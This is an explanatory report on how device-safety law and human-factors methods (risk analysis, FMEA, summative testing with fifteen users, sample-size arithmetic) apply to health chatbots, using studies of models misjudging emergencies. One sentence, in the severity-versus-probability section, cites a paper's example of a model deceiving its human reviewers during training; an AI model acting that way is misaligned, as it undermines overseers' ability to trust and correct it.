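None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

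| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act does not class a general chatbot as high-risk merely because people ask it about their health. The chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act does not specifically require these companies to test whether lay users can use the answers safely.

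### Should intended use decide?

Device law applies to a product only if it has a medical purpose, and the maker has a lot of control over what that purpose is. In the United States, a device is something intended for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. The AI Act similarly takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. It also reports that the agency published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026 and has yet to authorise any device that uses generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the outlet that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

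The main argument for relying on intended use is that it tells makers in advance which rules apply. If common use were enough, a search engine or an encyclopedia could become a medical device because many people consulted it about their symptoms. Its maker might then block all health questions, which would hurt people who have no professional to ask. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), urges the FDA not to extend the term "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include companies that make the models behind chatbots, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the FDA cannot rewrite the statute.

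However, a wrong dose is just as dangerous whether or not the maker advertised the chatbot for medical use. Relying on makers' claims can also favour companies that skip testing. A company that tests its chatbot on medical questions and advertises the results may bring it under device law, while a competitor that tests nothing and disclaims medical use may avoid that law entirely. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

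A disclaimer does not necessarily settle the question in the United States. The federal definition of intended use also allows the FDA to infer a maker's intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, including use that the maker knows about but never advertised. OpenAI has analysed how many people ask ChatGPT about health, so it can hardly claim not to know about that use. But this knowledge may not be enough to establish intent. Under the definition, a maker does not intend an unapproved use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. That rule does not cover public use of a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised.

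The FDA could instead regulate only what a product does when it gives medical advice. It already takes this approach to products that combine device functions with other functions. But a chatbot has no separate medical function to review, because the same model answers questions about insulin and holiday plans. A regulator would have to define which kinds of answer count as medical advice, such as a personal dose or a diagnosis, and the maker would have to recognise them reliably.

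Both legal systems already consider how people use a product in practice, but mostly after its intended use has brought it under the rules. For example, the maker of a glucose meter must write directions for its common uses, but the maker of a general chatbot that tells someone how much insulin to take has no such duty unless the chatbot counts as a medical device.

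## How are use errors found before a product is released?

A device maker has to show that lay users can operate its product safely, but its engineers know the product too well to make most of the mistakes those users will make. To find these mistakes before release, makers carry out a use-related risk analysis, which systematically lists the user's tasks, the errors possible in each, the harm each error could cause and the controls against it. The FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), draft guidance that mainly concerns medicines combined with a delivery device, recommends starting the analysis early in development and updating it even after the product goes on sale.

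The method has changed little in recent years. In August 2026 the FDA revised its main guidance on human factors for the first time since 2016. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the revision aligned the guidance's terminology with current standards and left its core expectations unchanged.

### From users to critical tasks

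The maker begins by describing the users, the settings and the interface. The interface is everything the user sees, hears or touches, including the packaging, instructions and training. The description should be specific enough to affect the design. For example, the FDA points out that diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves, so people with diabetes may struggle with a meter's small print and fiddly strips even if its engineers find them easy to use.

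The maker then breaks use into tasks. Most are actions, such as applying blood to a test strip. Others are knowledge tasks, which require the user to understand something in the labelling, such as when not to take a medicine. An observer can't easily see whether a user has understood a warning, so makers usually check these tasks by asking questions.

For each task, the maker asks what the user must perceive, understand and do. The FDA's draft includes a sample analysis of an auto-injector, a pen that delivers a drug when the user presses a green button against the skin and holds it for 10 seconds. The user has to hear a click, understand that the dose is incomplete until then, and keep pressing. But a person with poor hearing may miss the click, someone used to a faster pen may let go early, and someone with arthritis may be unable to hold on.

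Analysts next work out what harm each error could cause. Letting go of the button early gives too small a dose, which could worsen the patient's symptoms even if it happens once. In the same sample, a user who fails to pull off the cap on the first try only delays a drug that isn't urgent. The FDA therefore marks holding down the button as a critical task, but not removing the cap. If the same pen contained an emergency drug, removing the cap would be critical too. Analysts should also consider repetition, because an error that does little harm once may matter if the user makes it every week.

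For medical devices, a task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm. For products that combine a drug with a device, a task is critical if such an error could cause any harm. Both definitions count compromised medical care as harm. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) explains the table that the FDA has recommended for devices since May. Each row lists a task, a possible error, the hazardous situation, the harm and its severity, whether the task is critical, the control, and how the maker will test that control.

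### Two ways to search for errors

Makers can identify some possible use errors by reading complaints about similar products, searching the FDA's database of device problems, and asking the staff who train customers. They can also watch people use an existing product where they normally use it.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team then takes each task, asks how it could go wrong and traces the consequences. The team might include an engineer, a human factors specialist and a patient or clinician. A fault tree starts with a bad outcome and traces it back to possible causes. For example, if a person having a heart attack consults a chatbot and stays at home, they might have misread the reply or had no way to get to a hospital. On another branch, the person left out the chest pain and the chatbot did not ask about it. Both failures must occur for that branch to lead to the outcome,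 so preventing either one is enough to block it.

Both techniques depend on what the team can think of. The FDA notes that use errors often surprise analysts, and wants makers to follow the analysis by testing how people use the product under simulated conditions.

### Severity before probability

Some versions of FMEA rank failures by a score, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as usually combining severity with probability. Suppose a team rates both from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A fatal error that the team thinks is very rare scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a minor error it thinks is common scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the minor error ranks first. But the team has guessed the probabilities, and if the fatal error's true probability rating is 2, its score is 10 and it should rank first.

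Before release, nobody can estimate how often an unforeseen error will occur, but a doctor can say much more confidently what happens to a patient who gets half a dose. This is roughly why the FDA puts severity first. Likelihood is also hard to estimate for AI. One example in *The Role of Risk Modeling* is a model that deceives its human reviewers during training, and the paper puts the probability only at "low but non-zero". *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* likewise rates chatbot answers by the harm a patient could suffer from following them, and leaves likelihood out.

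Ranking by severity helps a maker choose between a pen's cap and its button, but it is much less useful when almost any task with a product could end in a death.

### Choosing and checking controls

For each error, the maker chooses one or more controls. The FDA takes its order of preference from ISO's risk management standard:

1. Safe design removes the opportunity for error, for example with a connector that fits only the correct part or by automating a step that people often get wrong.
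2. Protective measures in the product block an error or draw attention to it, as a safety guard or a low-battery alarm does.
3. Information and training tell the user how to avoid the error.

Instructions and training rank last among risk controls because users may not have the leaflet at hand when they need it, and people forget their training. Makers still rely on them. In the FDA's auto-injector sample, the control listed for the critical button is an instruction to hold it until the click, while the non-critical cap has a design control, a shape that comes off with a light pull.

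The maker tests the product during design to find and fix problems, a process called formative evaluation. Early on, this can be as simple as guiding a few people through a mock-up while they think aloud. Later, participants try realistic tasks on their own. The maker changes the design and tests it again, checking that new controls have not created new hazards. Employees may take part, but their results can be misleading if they already know the product. The FDA says that if the maker skips this stage and the final test reveals design flaws, that test has in effect become a formative evaluation.

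The analysis can also show how much evidence a product needs. In one of the FDA's draft examples, nurses use a prefilled syringe with a familiar design in non-emergency settings, and the FDA accepts the maker's analysis without results from a final usability test. In another, untrained people use an auto-injector in an emergency, possibly for the first time and amid noise and panic, and the FDA wants those results. Both products inject a drug, but the nurses' training and experience reduce the evidence needed.

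### A worked example: advice on emergency care

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant that asks about symptoms and advises whether to seek emergency care. It sells one version to telephone services, where nurses enter what callers tell them, and offers another directly to the public.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote a case about a patient whose messages contain misspellings. The patient first reports throwing up and feeling sick, and suggests food poisoning. The patient only later mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, stomach pain, odd breathing and a plan to go to sleep. The patient may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can follow a lack of insulin and can kill. The two tables apply the method to this patient, using illustrative errors and controls.

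**The nurse's version**

| Task | Possible error | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to ask | Opens the assistant when the caller plainly needs an ambulance | Treatment starts late | The call screen checks for collapse and severe breathing trouble before the assistant opens |
| Describing symptoms | Enters the vomiting but overlooks diabetes in the patient's notes | The assistant rates the case too low | The assistant imports illnesses and medicines from the record |
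| Answering follow-up questions | Guesses an answer instead of asking the caller | A danger sign stays hidden | A "not yet asked" option keeps the case open |
| Interpreting the reply | Accepts a low rating without checking it | The nurse misses the emergency | The nurse enters a rating before the assistant shows its own |
| Acting | Forgets to arrange transport during a busy shift | The patient waits at home | An urgent case stays on screen until somebody confirms transport |
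| Watching for changes | Does not call back | Nobody notices that the patient is worse | The system schedules the call |

**The public version**

| Task | Possible error | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to ask | Assumes food poisoning and asks only about settling the stomach | The question of urgency never comes up | The assistant checks for danger signs whenever a message mentions symptoms |
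| Describing symptoms | Leaves out diabetes because it seems unrelated | The advice fits a different illness | The assistant asks about illnesses and medicines before advising |
| Answering follow-up questions | Stops replying, or does not recognise a medical term | The assistant lacks the decisive fact | It asks one plain question at a time and treats silence as a reason for caution |
| Interpreting the reply | Reads the tips on fluids and misses the warning below them | The patient stays at home | The reply opens with a single recommended action |
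| Acting | Decides to sleep first, or has no transport | Ketoacidosis gets worse | The assistant asks whether the user can leave now and offers to call an ambulance |
| Watching for changes | Falls asleep alone | Nobody notices confusion or worse breathing | The assistant asks the user to have somebody stay, and checks in later |

All six tasks are critical in both tables, because an error in any of them could leave ketoacidosis untreated. The two versions are therefore equally dangerous in terms of severity, but they differ in how likely each error is and who might catch it. Most of the controls for the nurse rely on the telephone service's records, staff or procedures. Home users do not have these, so the company has to build nearly all the controls into the assistant.

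### Testing the controls on real models

Researchers have already tested a control similar to the one for describing symptoms. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave four cases, including the vomiting patient, to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a general instruction to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, none of the 12 new first replies gave home-care advice.

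The control worked by that measure, but these patients followed a script that would have revealed the important facts anyway. In a second test, another AI model played the patient and disclosed medical facts only when asked. Without the instruction, diabetes came up in one of three conversations before a scripted message revealed the skipped insulin. With the instruction, the models asked questions before advising, but none of their questions brought up the diabetes before that message. Once they learned of the skipped insulin, all of them recognised the danger. The samples are tiny, and the researchers scored the transcripts themselves, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how often.

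Analysis alone is not enough, because it can miss errors that few teams would think to list. For example, when a 60-year-old with stomach pain typed that he was going to "drink and sleep", one model took this to mean water and said that small sips were a good idea.

A control can also reduce one harm while increasing another. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 269 patient descriptions, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, down from 15.7%. But in cases where it should have asked for more information or advised self-care, it recommended professional care 56.9% of the time, up from 43.1%. Sending everyone to hospital would eliminate missed emergencies, but it would also cause unnecessary trips and make emergency departments more crowded.

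Interpreting the reply deserves its own row because a reply can be medically sound and still confuse the reader. CARE-Bench includes a long ChatGPT answer to somebody who felt dizzy. It began with advice to sit down and sip water, then listed reasons to call 911 and common causes, and only then asked the questions that would have determined what the person should do. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a person with heart disease who reported occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and advised emergency care if certain warning signs occurred. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the reply made urgent care conditional when the symptoms already called for immediate guidance. A triage nurse would probably have spotted the problem, but the patient had asked because they could not judge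 the symptoms themselves.

Clear advice has no effect unless the user acts on it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, so the figure does not measure harm, but it is a good reason to treat acting on advice as a separate task.

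Developers have begun to run test-and-fix cycles like those of formative evaluation. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users modelled on the people expected to use three WhatsApp triage chatbots, including people who mix English and Hindi. The tests showed that chatbots based on MedGemma, a medically trained model, wrote replies too long for a phone screen. A 600-character limit did not fully solve this, and the developers had to revise the instructions further. They also tested, before and after changes, how the chatbots responded to users who played down their symptoms.

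Tests with simulated users are cheap enough to repeat after every change, but the simulated users are also language models, and Hua and colleagues warn that real patients may answer differently. A simulated patient does not feel sick or put the phone down halfway through a reply. The FDA's approach requires testing with people who represent the real users, so simulation can find errors earlier but cannot replace that testing.

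### Tasks that nobody can list in full

The emergency assistant has six tasks because the company decided what it was for. A general-purpose chatbot isn't limited to a set purpose, so any list of its tasks would be out of date as soon as users thought of a new one.

Analysts of other complicated systems have dealt with this by narrowing the scope. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) examines a robot that helps with breast screening. Because people could do so many things around the robot, the paper analyses a single screening procedure and lists radiographers' and patients' errors separately. Radiographers' errors tended to involve timing, attention or relying too much on the automation, while patients' errors came more from movement, discomfort or misunderstanding.

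A chatbot's maker could similarly choose the types of task that can do the most harm, such as judging urgent symptoms, working out doses or stopping a prescribed drug, and analyse a few scenarios for each. This is feasible and fits the FDA's preference for prioritising by severity, but the maker may overlook a dangerous type of task. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide had asked about his diet, and a team listing dangerous medical questions might well have left out questions about salt.

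Usage logs can show some of what a team would miss. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when many clinics are closed. A team can use this in the first step of the analysis to describe a user who may be tired, worried and unable to reach a doctor before morning. Logs could also supply some of the probabilities that device makers lack, such as how often people with vomiting mention their medicines unprompted. But logs don't contain facts the user left out, and they rarely show what happened afterwards.

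Another option is to restore limits on what the product can do. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that follows fixed medical flowcharts, so its designers know in advance which questions it can ask. The system can still choose the wrong chart. It mixed up the charts for facial pain and headache when a user had an aching forehead, and the charts for general illness and confusion in older people when an older person felt generally unwell. Choosing the chart has become a critical task, but the maker can list and test it.

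### Replies that vary

A glucose meter always shows a given reading the same way, so its maker can analyse how people might misread it. A chatbot may word its advice differently each time, or change the advice itself. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that borderline recommendations shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message included family or friends playing down the symptoms. The row for interpreting the reply therefore has to cover a range of possible replies, and the maker has to sample many replies to find that range.

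Updates make use errors harder to find before release. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of approved software that detects lesions in the gut. If its maker improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, the FDA recommends submitting only a brief human factors summary. A chatbot's model and interface can't be separated this way, because the replies are a large part of the interface and changing the model changes them. When asked to define a complex interface, Maiorana said that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means, which is one reason the FDA has not set a definition.

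### User error or system failure?

Suppose the vomiting patient never mentions diabetes, the assistant never asks, and the patient stays at home. Under the FDA's definition, this can be a use error as long as the device's failure was not the only cause. But it is odd to blame patients for omitting a fact they had no way of knowing was important, when drawing out such facts is a normal part of a nurse's job.

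Language models often fail to ask for missing information. In CARE-Bench, models asked in only 19.0% of the cases where they should have, or 33.5% with the short instruction. Tests of older models found the same weakness. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that in 30% of 943 failed consultations, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. This happened more often with simulated patients of low literacy, who described their symptoms vaguely. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the most common gap for most models was failing to ask about past illnesses. Newer models may ask more often, but a maker would need to test this with incomplete descriptions, because a test that supplies all the facts cannot detect the problem.

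Engineers have started to adapt their methods so that they need not attribute each failure to either people or technology. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends failure mode and effects analysis to cover human and organisational causes, such as automation bias and unclear procedures for escalating problems, alongside faults in data and models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the people and machines in a system control one another. Analysts ask whether each action could cause harm by being absent, wrong, mistimed or out of order, and then look for the causes. For example, giving home-care advice before asking about diabetes is an action out of order, regardless of who is to blame for the missing information.

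Hua and colleagues propose that makers of health assistants specify what information the product collects first, how it interrupts an unsafe plan, when it recommends urgent care and when it declines to advise. If the specification requires the assistant to ask about diabetes and insulin before giving any advice on vomiting, failing to ask is a product fault that the maker can test for and fix. Without that requirement, the maker can record the same conversation as a use error.

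## What can a final usability test with fifteen people show?

After finishing a product's design, the maker runs a summative usability test, which US regulators call human factors validation testing. People like the eventual users try the product under realistic conditions. The test checks whether the controls from the risk analysis work for people who had no part in the design. The FDA's 2016 guidance set a general minimum of 15 participants for each group of users, which seems very few for a product that millions of people may buy.

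The August 2026 revision left the FDA's expectations for this test essentially unchanged. According to Research Collective, a consultancy, the revision updated definitions, shortened the section on documentation, and removed a model report, whose equivalent is now in separate guidance from May. The new definition of abnormal use puts less emphasis on recklessness and sabotage but still covers only deliberate acts.

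### A realistic trial of the finished product

Participants receive the final product with the packaging, labels and instructions that buyers will get. They carry out every critical task in an order that resembles normal use. The FDA wants the test to reproduce any conditions that might affect performance, such as dim light, distractions or several alarms at once. The maker decides beforehand what counts as success on each task.

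Nobody coaches the participants. They may read the instructions, but staff do not tell them to, because many people at home won't read them. If customers will have a telephone helpline, participants may call it, but the person who answers must not be in the room or guide them through the test's tasks. Thinking aloud is useful in earlier tests but is not acceptable in this one, because people don't normally narrate what they do.

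Participants also get only the training that real users would get, which for many home products is none. If real users receive training, the maker leaves a gap between training and the test because people forget. An hour can be enough, but a day or more may be appropriate when forgetting is itself a source of risk. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump*, 12 nurses from two hospitals in Tianjin, China, received training on the pump before the test. Their results may represent nurses who get similar training, but not a relative who runs a pump at home with only the leaflet.

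The number of attempts each participant gets should also match real use. For an over-the-counter defibrillator, the FDA recommends a single attempt, because further practice would be irrelevant in an emergency. For a product that people use often and learn gradually, several attempts may be appropriate.

Staff record errors as well as close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake or struggles but recovers before harm could occur. They time a task only if speed matters medically. For knowledge tasks, they ask open, neutral questions.

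Testers then interview the participants, because observation alone often doesn't show why someone made an error. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Afterwards they say the on-screen options confused them, and two others who made no error describe the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in a second test. Observation is still necessary, because some people make several errors without noticing any.

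Some errors do not lead to a redesign. For example, several people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know the infection risk, but one reason they give is "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because further changes to the meter would probably not help and its benefits outweigh the risk. The test itself can also cause errors. For instance, a participant might not check an expiry date because he assumes the staff would not hand him an expired part. If a maker attributes many errors to the test, the test may not have been realistic enough and may need repeating.

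When the test reveals a serious error that a better design could prevent, the maker must provide new data showing that its changes reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Promising clearer labels, more training or a fix in the next version is not enough. The new test can cover only the parts of the product that the changes affect. This rule is especially important for products sold to the public, because adding a warning is often the cheapest response to a failed test, and many home users will not read it.

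### Separate groups for professionals and the public

If both professionals and lay users will operate a product, the FDA treats them as distinct populations and wants at least 15 participants from each. It does the same for adults and children, and for any other groups whose characteristics or tasks would probably change how they use the product. A test of a device for nurses, adult patients and child patients would therefore need at least 45 participants.

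A usability test should count lay users and professionals separately. Suppose 20% of lay users would make a dangerous error that professionals never make. A 30-person test with 27 professionals and three lay users would have only a 49% chance of revealing the error. With 15 lay users, the chance is 96%.

The 15 participants also have to be representative of their user group. If 5% of buyers have a hand tremor, a random sample of 15 will include none of them 46% of the time, so the maker has to recruit some deliberately. The maker's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases where all the users are employees. Participants should normally live in the United States, because language, units of measurement and medical practice differ elsewhere.

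### Which applications need test results

A maker may run a summative test without having to send the results to the regulator. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), non-binding guidance published on 29 May and in effect since 1 August, explains what to include in an application. It has three categories. Fiala and Maiorana explained to manufacturers in July that the category determines how much a maker submits, not how it should design or test the product.

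The maker first asks whether it is modifying an existing product and, if so, whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. It then checks whether a new product has critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. If so, it considers how people have used similar interfaces, how complex this one is and whether the existing controls are adequate.

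| Category | When it applies | What the maker submits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modification does not affect how people use the product | A conclusion and a short summary | Better detection software with the same interface |
| 2 | There are no new or affected critical tasks, or other evidence makes test results unnecessary | A description of the users, interface and known problems, with reasons for omitting test results | A simple single-use lancet, similar to lancets already on the market for many years |
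| 3 | There are new or affected critical tasks, and the other evidence is not enough | A full report with the risk analysis and summative test | An infusion pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen |

Under the 2022 draft of the FDA's guidance, any new or affected critical task put a product in category 3. The final version leaves more to judgement. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, asks whether every complex interface will need test results or whether a long record of safe use could be enough, and expects the FDA and industry to disagree at times. Lenz advises companies to be ready to share their results in any case, because FDA reviewers are used to seeing them. When a maker modifies a product, it can sometimes explain why a new test isn't needed instead of running one. Al-Faruque (2026) writes in *FDA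 provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that this explanation should include objective evidence that the existing controls still work.

A company that wants to sell a clinic's device to the public changes both the device's users and its setting, so category 1 does not apply. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists a new setting as a factor in favour of testing, along with novel technology, recalls caused by use errors and more severe possible harm. Unless the device is very simple, category 3 will probably apply.

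### The arithmetic of a small sample

If a user makes a particular error with probability p, the chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the test reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing an error that one user in ten makes, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that one user in a hundred makes.

| Users who make the error | Chance that 5 people reveal it | Chance that 15 people reveal it | Chance that 300 people reveal it | Number affected among 100 million users |
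|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 76% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 25 million |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | Over 99.9% | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 95% | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 26% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3% | 10,000 |

Only the first row favours small tests. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* cites the same figures for five and 15 people from an international technical report, which also recommends at least 15 participants for a summative test. Further down the table, a test with 15 people has almost no chance of finding an error that could still affect a very large number of users.

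Even if none of the 15 people makes the error, up to 18% of users could still make it, at 95% confidence. The usual way to calculate this limit is to find the error rate at which a test would show no errors only 5% of the time. For 15 people, solving (1 − p)^15 = 0.05 gives p = 18%. Among 100 million users, that would be 18 million people.

With 300 participants and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1%, or a million people. When no one makes the error, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of participants. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a maker would need to test about 30,000 people and see no errors, and up to 10,000 of its 100 million users might still make the error.

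These figures count each user once, but people use many products repeatedly. If an error occurs in one of every 1,000 uses, about 5% of people who use the product weekly will make that error within a year.

A product can also have many uncommon flaws. If it has 20 independent flaws, each of which causes 1% of users to make an error, a test with 15 people has a 95% chance of revealing at least one, but on average it reveals only about three. If the maker fixes those three perfectly, 16% of users will still run into at least one of the other 17, compared with 18% before. Fixing the problems a test finds is useful, but it does not show that few remain.

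### Why the FDA accepts fifteen

The FDA uses the test to find which part of the interface leads to an error and why, not to measure how often people make errors. If 15 people took part in the infusion-line example, three errors would suggest a rate of 20%, but this would be a very poor estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 48%. The maker could still fix the screen, because the interviews had revealed the cause.

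The FDA sets no numerical pass mark for a final usability test. If it allowed errors by up to 10% of participants, a product could pass even if one of 15 participants made a potentially fatal mistake. The FDA instead requires an explanation for that one mistake. If serious errors persist, the maker must show that it cannot practically reduce them further and that the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

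Simulation also allows a small test to cover rare situations. Suppose an alarm sounds in only one of every 10,000 uses, but half of all users would respond wrongly. Observers of ordinary use might wait years to see the problem. In a simulation, every participant hears the alarm, and at least one of the 15 will almost certainly respond wrongly. The chance of catching an error in such a test depends on how often people make it once the situation arises. But a maker can only simulate situations that it has thought of.

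The number 15 comes largely from one experiment. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, had 60 people use the same software, then drew random groups from them to see how many of the known problems each group would have found. The FDA reproduces the results:

| People in each group | Problems found by the worst group | Average found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
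| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Groups of five were unreliable, which casts doubt on the common belief that five users are enough. Increasing the group from 15 to 30 added only about two percentage points to the average. The FDA therefore considers 15 a practical minimum and says some types of device may need more.

However, the percentages include only problems that came up among the 60 people. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of affecting none of them, and overlooking it would then not lower any group's percentage. The experiment is good evidence that 15 people can find most of the common problems in one piece of software, but weak evidence about rare problems or about a medical device with very different users.

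The FDA acknowledges that formulas for sample size rest on unrealistic assumptions, including that everyone is equally likely to encounter a given problem. Using an average rate for all problems also overstates how many a test will find. If half of a product's problems each affect 50% of users and the other half each affect 5%, the average is 27.5%. Putting that average into the formula suggests that 15 people would find 99% of the problems, but they would actually find about 77%, because they would miss nearly half of the rarer ones.

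A maker could instead decide the number of participants during the test. *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump* proposes using a statistical model to monitor how effectively a study is finding problems, and continuing until it reaches a target set in advance. This makes sense for high-risk products, because a maker whose participants keep finding new problems would have to continue testing. It also makes the cost harder to predict, which may be one reason a fixed minimum is attractive.

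The FDA's defence of small tests is convincing as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that errors are rare. For home HIV tests, the agency also relied on much larger studies, such as one in which 1,593 people tested themselves with INSTI, because it needed to know how often users got a wrong result. A product for 100 million people needs both kinds of evidence if even a small error rate could cause serious harm.

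### Testing a conversational AI

The summative test is meant for a product that its maker can finish, test and then sell unchanged. A chatbot's replies vary, its users write their own inputs, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. Applying the FDA's principles to a chatbot would require several changes.

**Varied users.** Glucose meter users all apply blood to the same kind of strip, but people describe a stomach ache in different words, so the choice of participants determines much of what the test covers. By the FDA's criterion, distinct populations might include teenagers, parents asking about a child, people with low literacy, people writing in a second language, and people whose illness affects their judgement, as bromism did for the man who replaced his table salt. Adding other adults makes six groups, which at fifteen per group requires at least 90 participants.

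Deciding which symptoms to mention is a critical task, so staff should not give participants a list to copy. They could instead show a short film of somebody falling ill and let each participant decide what to type. Even then, a healthy volunteer does not have the pain or fear of a real patient. The FDA recommends testing under actual use when simulation is inadequate. It gives the example of a home dialysis machine, because a test in a conference room might not predict what happens in a home. For a chatbot, volunteers could ask about their own health while a clinician watches and steps in if the advice is dangerous. That supervision would make the test less realistic, but leaving it out would be hard to justify.

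**Long conversations.** If each reply has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, a conversation with three replies has a 6% chance of at least one, and a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance. This assumes the replies are independent, but in practice one mistake may lead to another, or the chatbot may correct itself. Participants therefore need to continue for as long as real users would, and some scenarios should reveal a decisive fact late, such as a skipped insulin injection.

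The test should also cover people who have used the chatbot for some time. Schmettow, Schnittker and Schraagen (2017), in *An extended protocol for usability validation of medical devices*, criticise the usual studies for observing users at a single point in time and ignoring how they learn. After a month with a chatbot, some people may describe their symptoms better, while others may have received so many good answers that they no longer check them. A maker could check for both effects by testing the same people on their first day and again several weeks later.

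**Repeated runs.** Fifteen participants who each hold one conversation see only a tiny sample of the chatbot's possible replies. Suppose each conversation contains one important reply, 1% of these replies are dangerous, and users accept 80% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous reply would then go uncaught in 0.8% of conversations, and a test with 15 conversations would have only an 11% chance of showing this failure even once.

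The maker can improve its odds of finding dangerous replies by testing the chatbot and the users separately. It would first collect the participants' messages and run each one through the chatbot thousands of times, with clinicians checking the replies. If 3,000 runs of one message produced no dangerous reply, the true rate for that message would probably be below 0.1%. But those runs would cover only one way of asking, so the maker would also need messages from many people.

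It would then show any dangerous replies to a new group of participants, without saying which replies are wrong, and see who notices. Like the simulated alarm, this exposes everyone to an event that is rare in ordinary use. If 80% of people accept a dangerous reply, a test with 15 participants would almost certainly reveal the problem, and one with 300 would measure that percentage to within about five points. Staff would have to correct the advice before anyone acted on it.

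Repeated runs can also help find causes. Staff can ask a participant why she ignored a warning. To test the chatbot, they can change one detail of her message at a time, such as her age or a remark that her husband thinks she is fine, and see which change alters the advice.

**Retesting after updates.** In an FDA webinar (2016), a software developer asked whether the company could collect human factors data in stages while parts of the design were still changing. Xin Feng, from the agency's human factors team, replied that the report should include results from earlier stages, but that the final test must use the final interface. A chatbot's replies are part of its interface, so results from an old model would not meet that standard for a new one.

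The May guidance requires objective evidence, so after each update the maker could run a stored set of messages through the old and new versions and compare the replies. If the advice on a critical task changed, or an important warning moved further down the reply, the maker would test the new version with people. The FDA allows makers of modified devices to retest only what the change affects, but engineers often cannot predict which of a language model's answers a change will affect. The comparison should therefore cover every critical task the maker has identified.

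Fifteen people are far too few to show that an update has not made a chatbot less safe. Suppose that 5% of users misjudge an emergency with the old version and 10% do so with the new one. By a standard calculation, the maker would need about 435 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study is feasible, since one trial of chatbots for medical advice enrolled 1,298 members of the public. But repeating it for 12 updates a year would take more than 5,000 participants, even if the maker reused each version's results in the next comparison. The maker might prefer to update less often, or to keep an older, tested version for health questions while it tests the new one.

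## Can labels and warnings make a product safe for untrained users?

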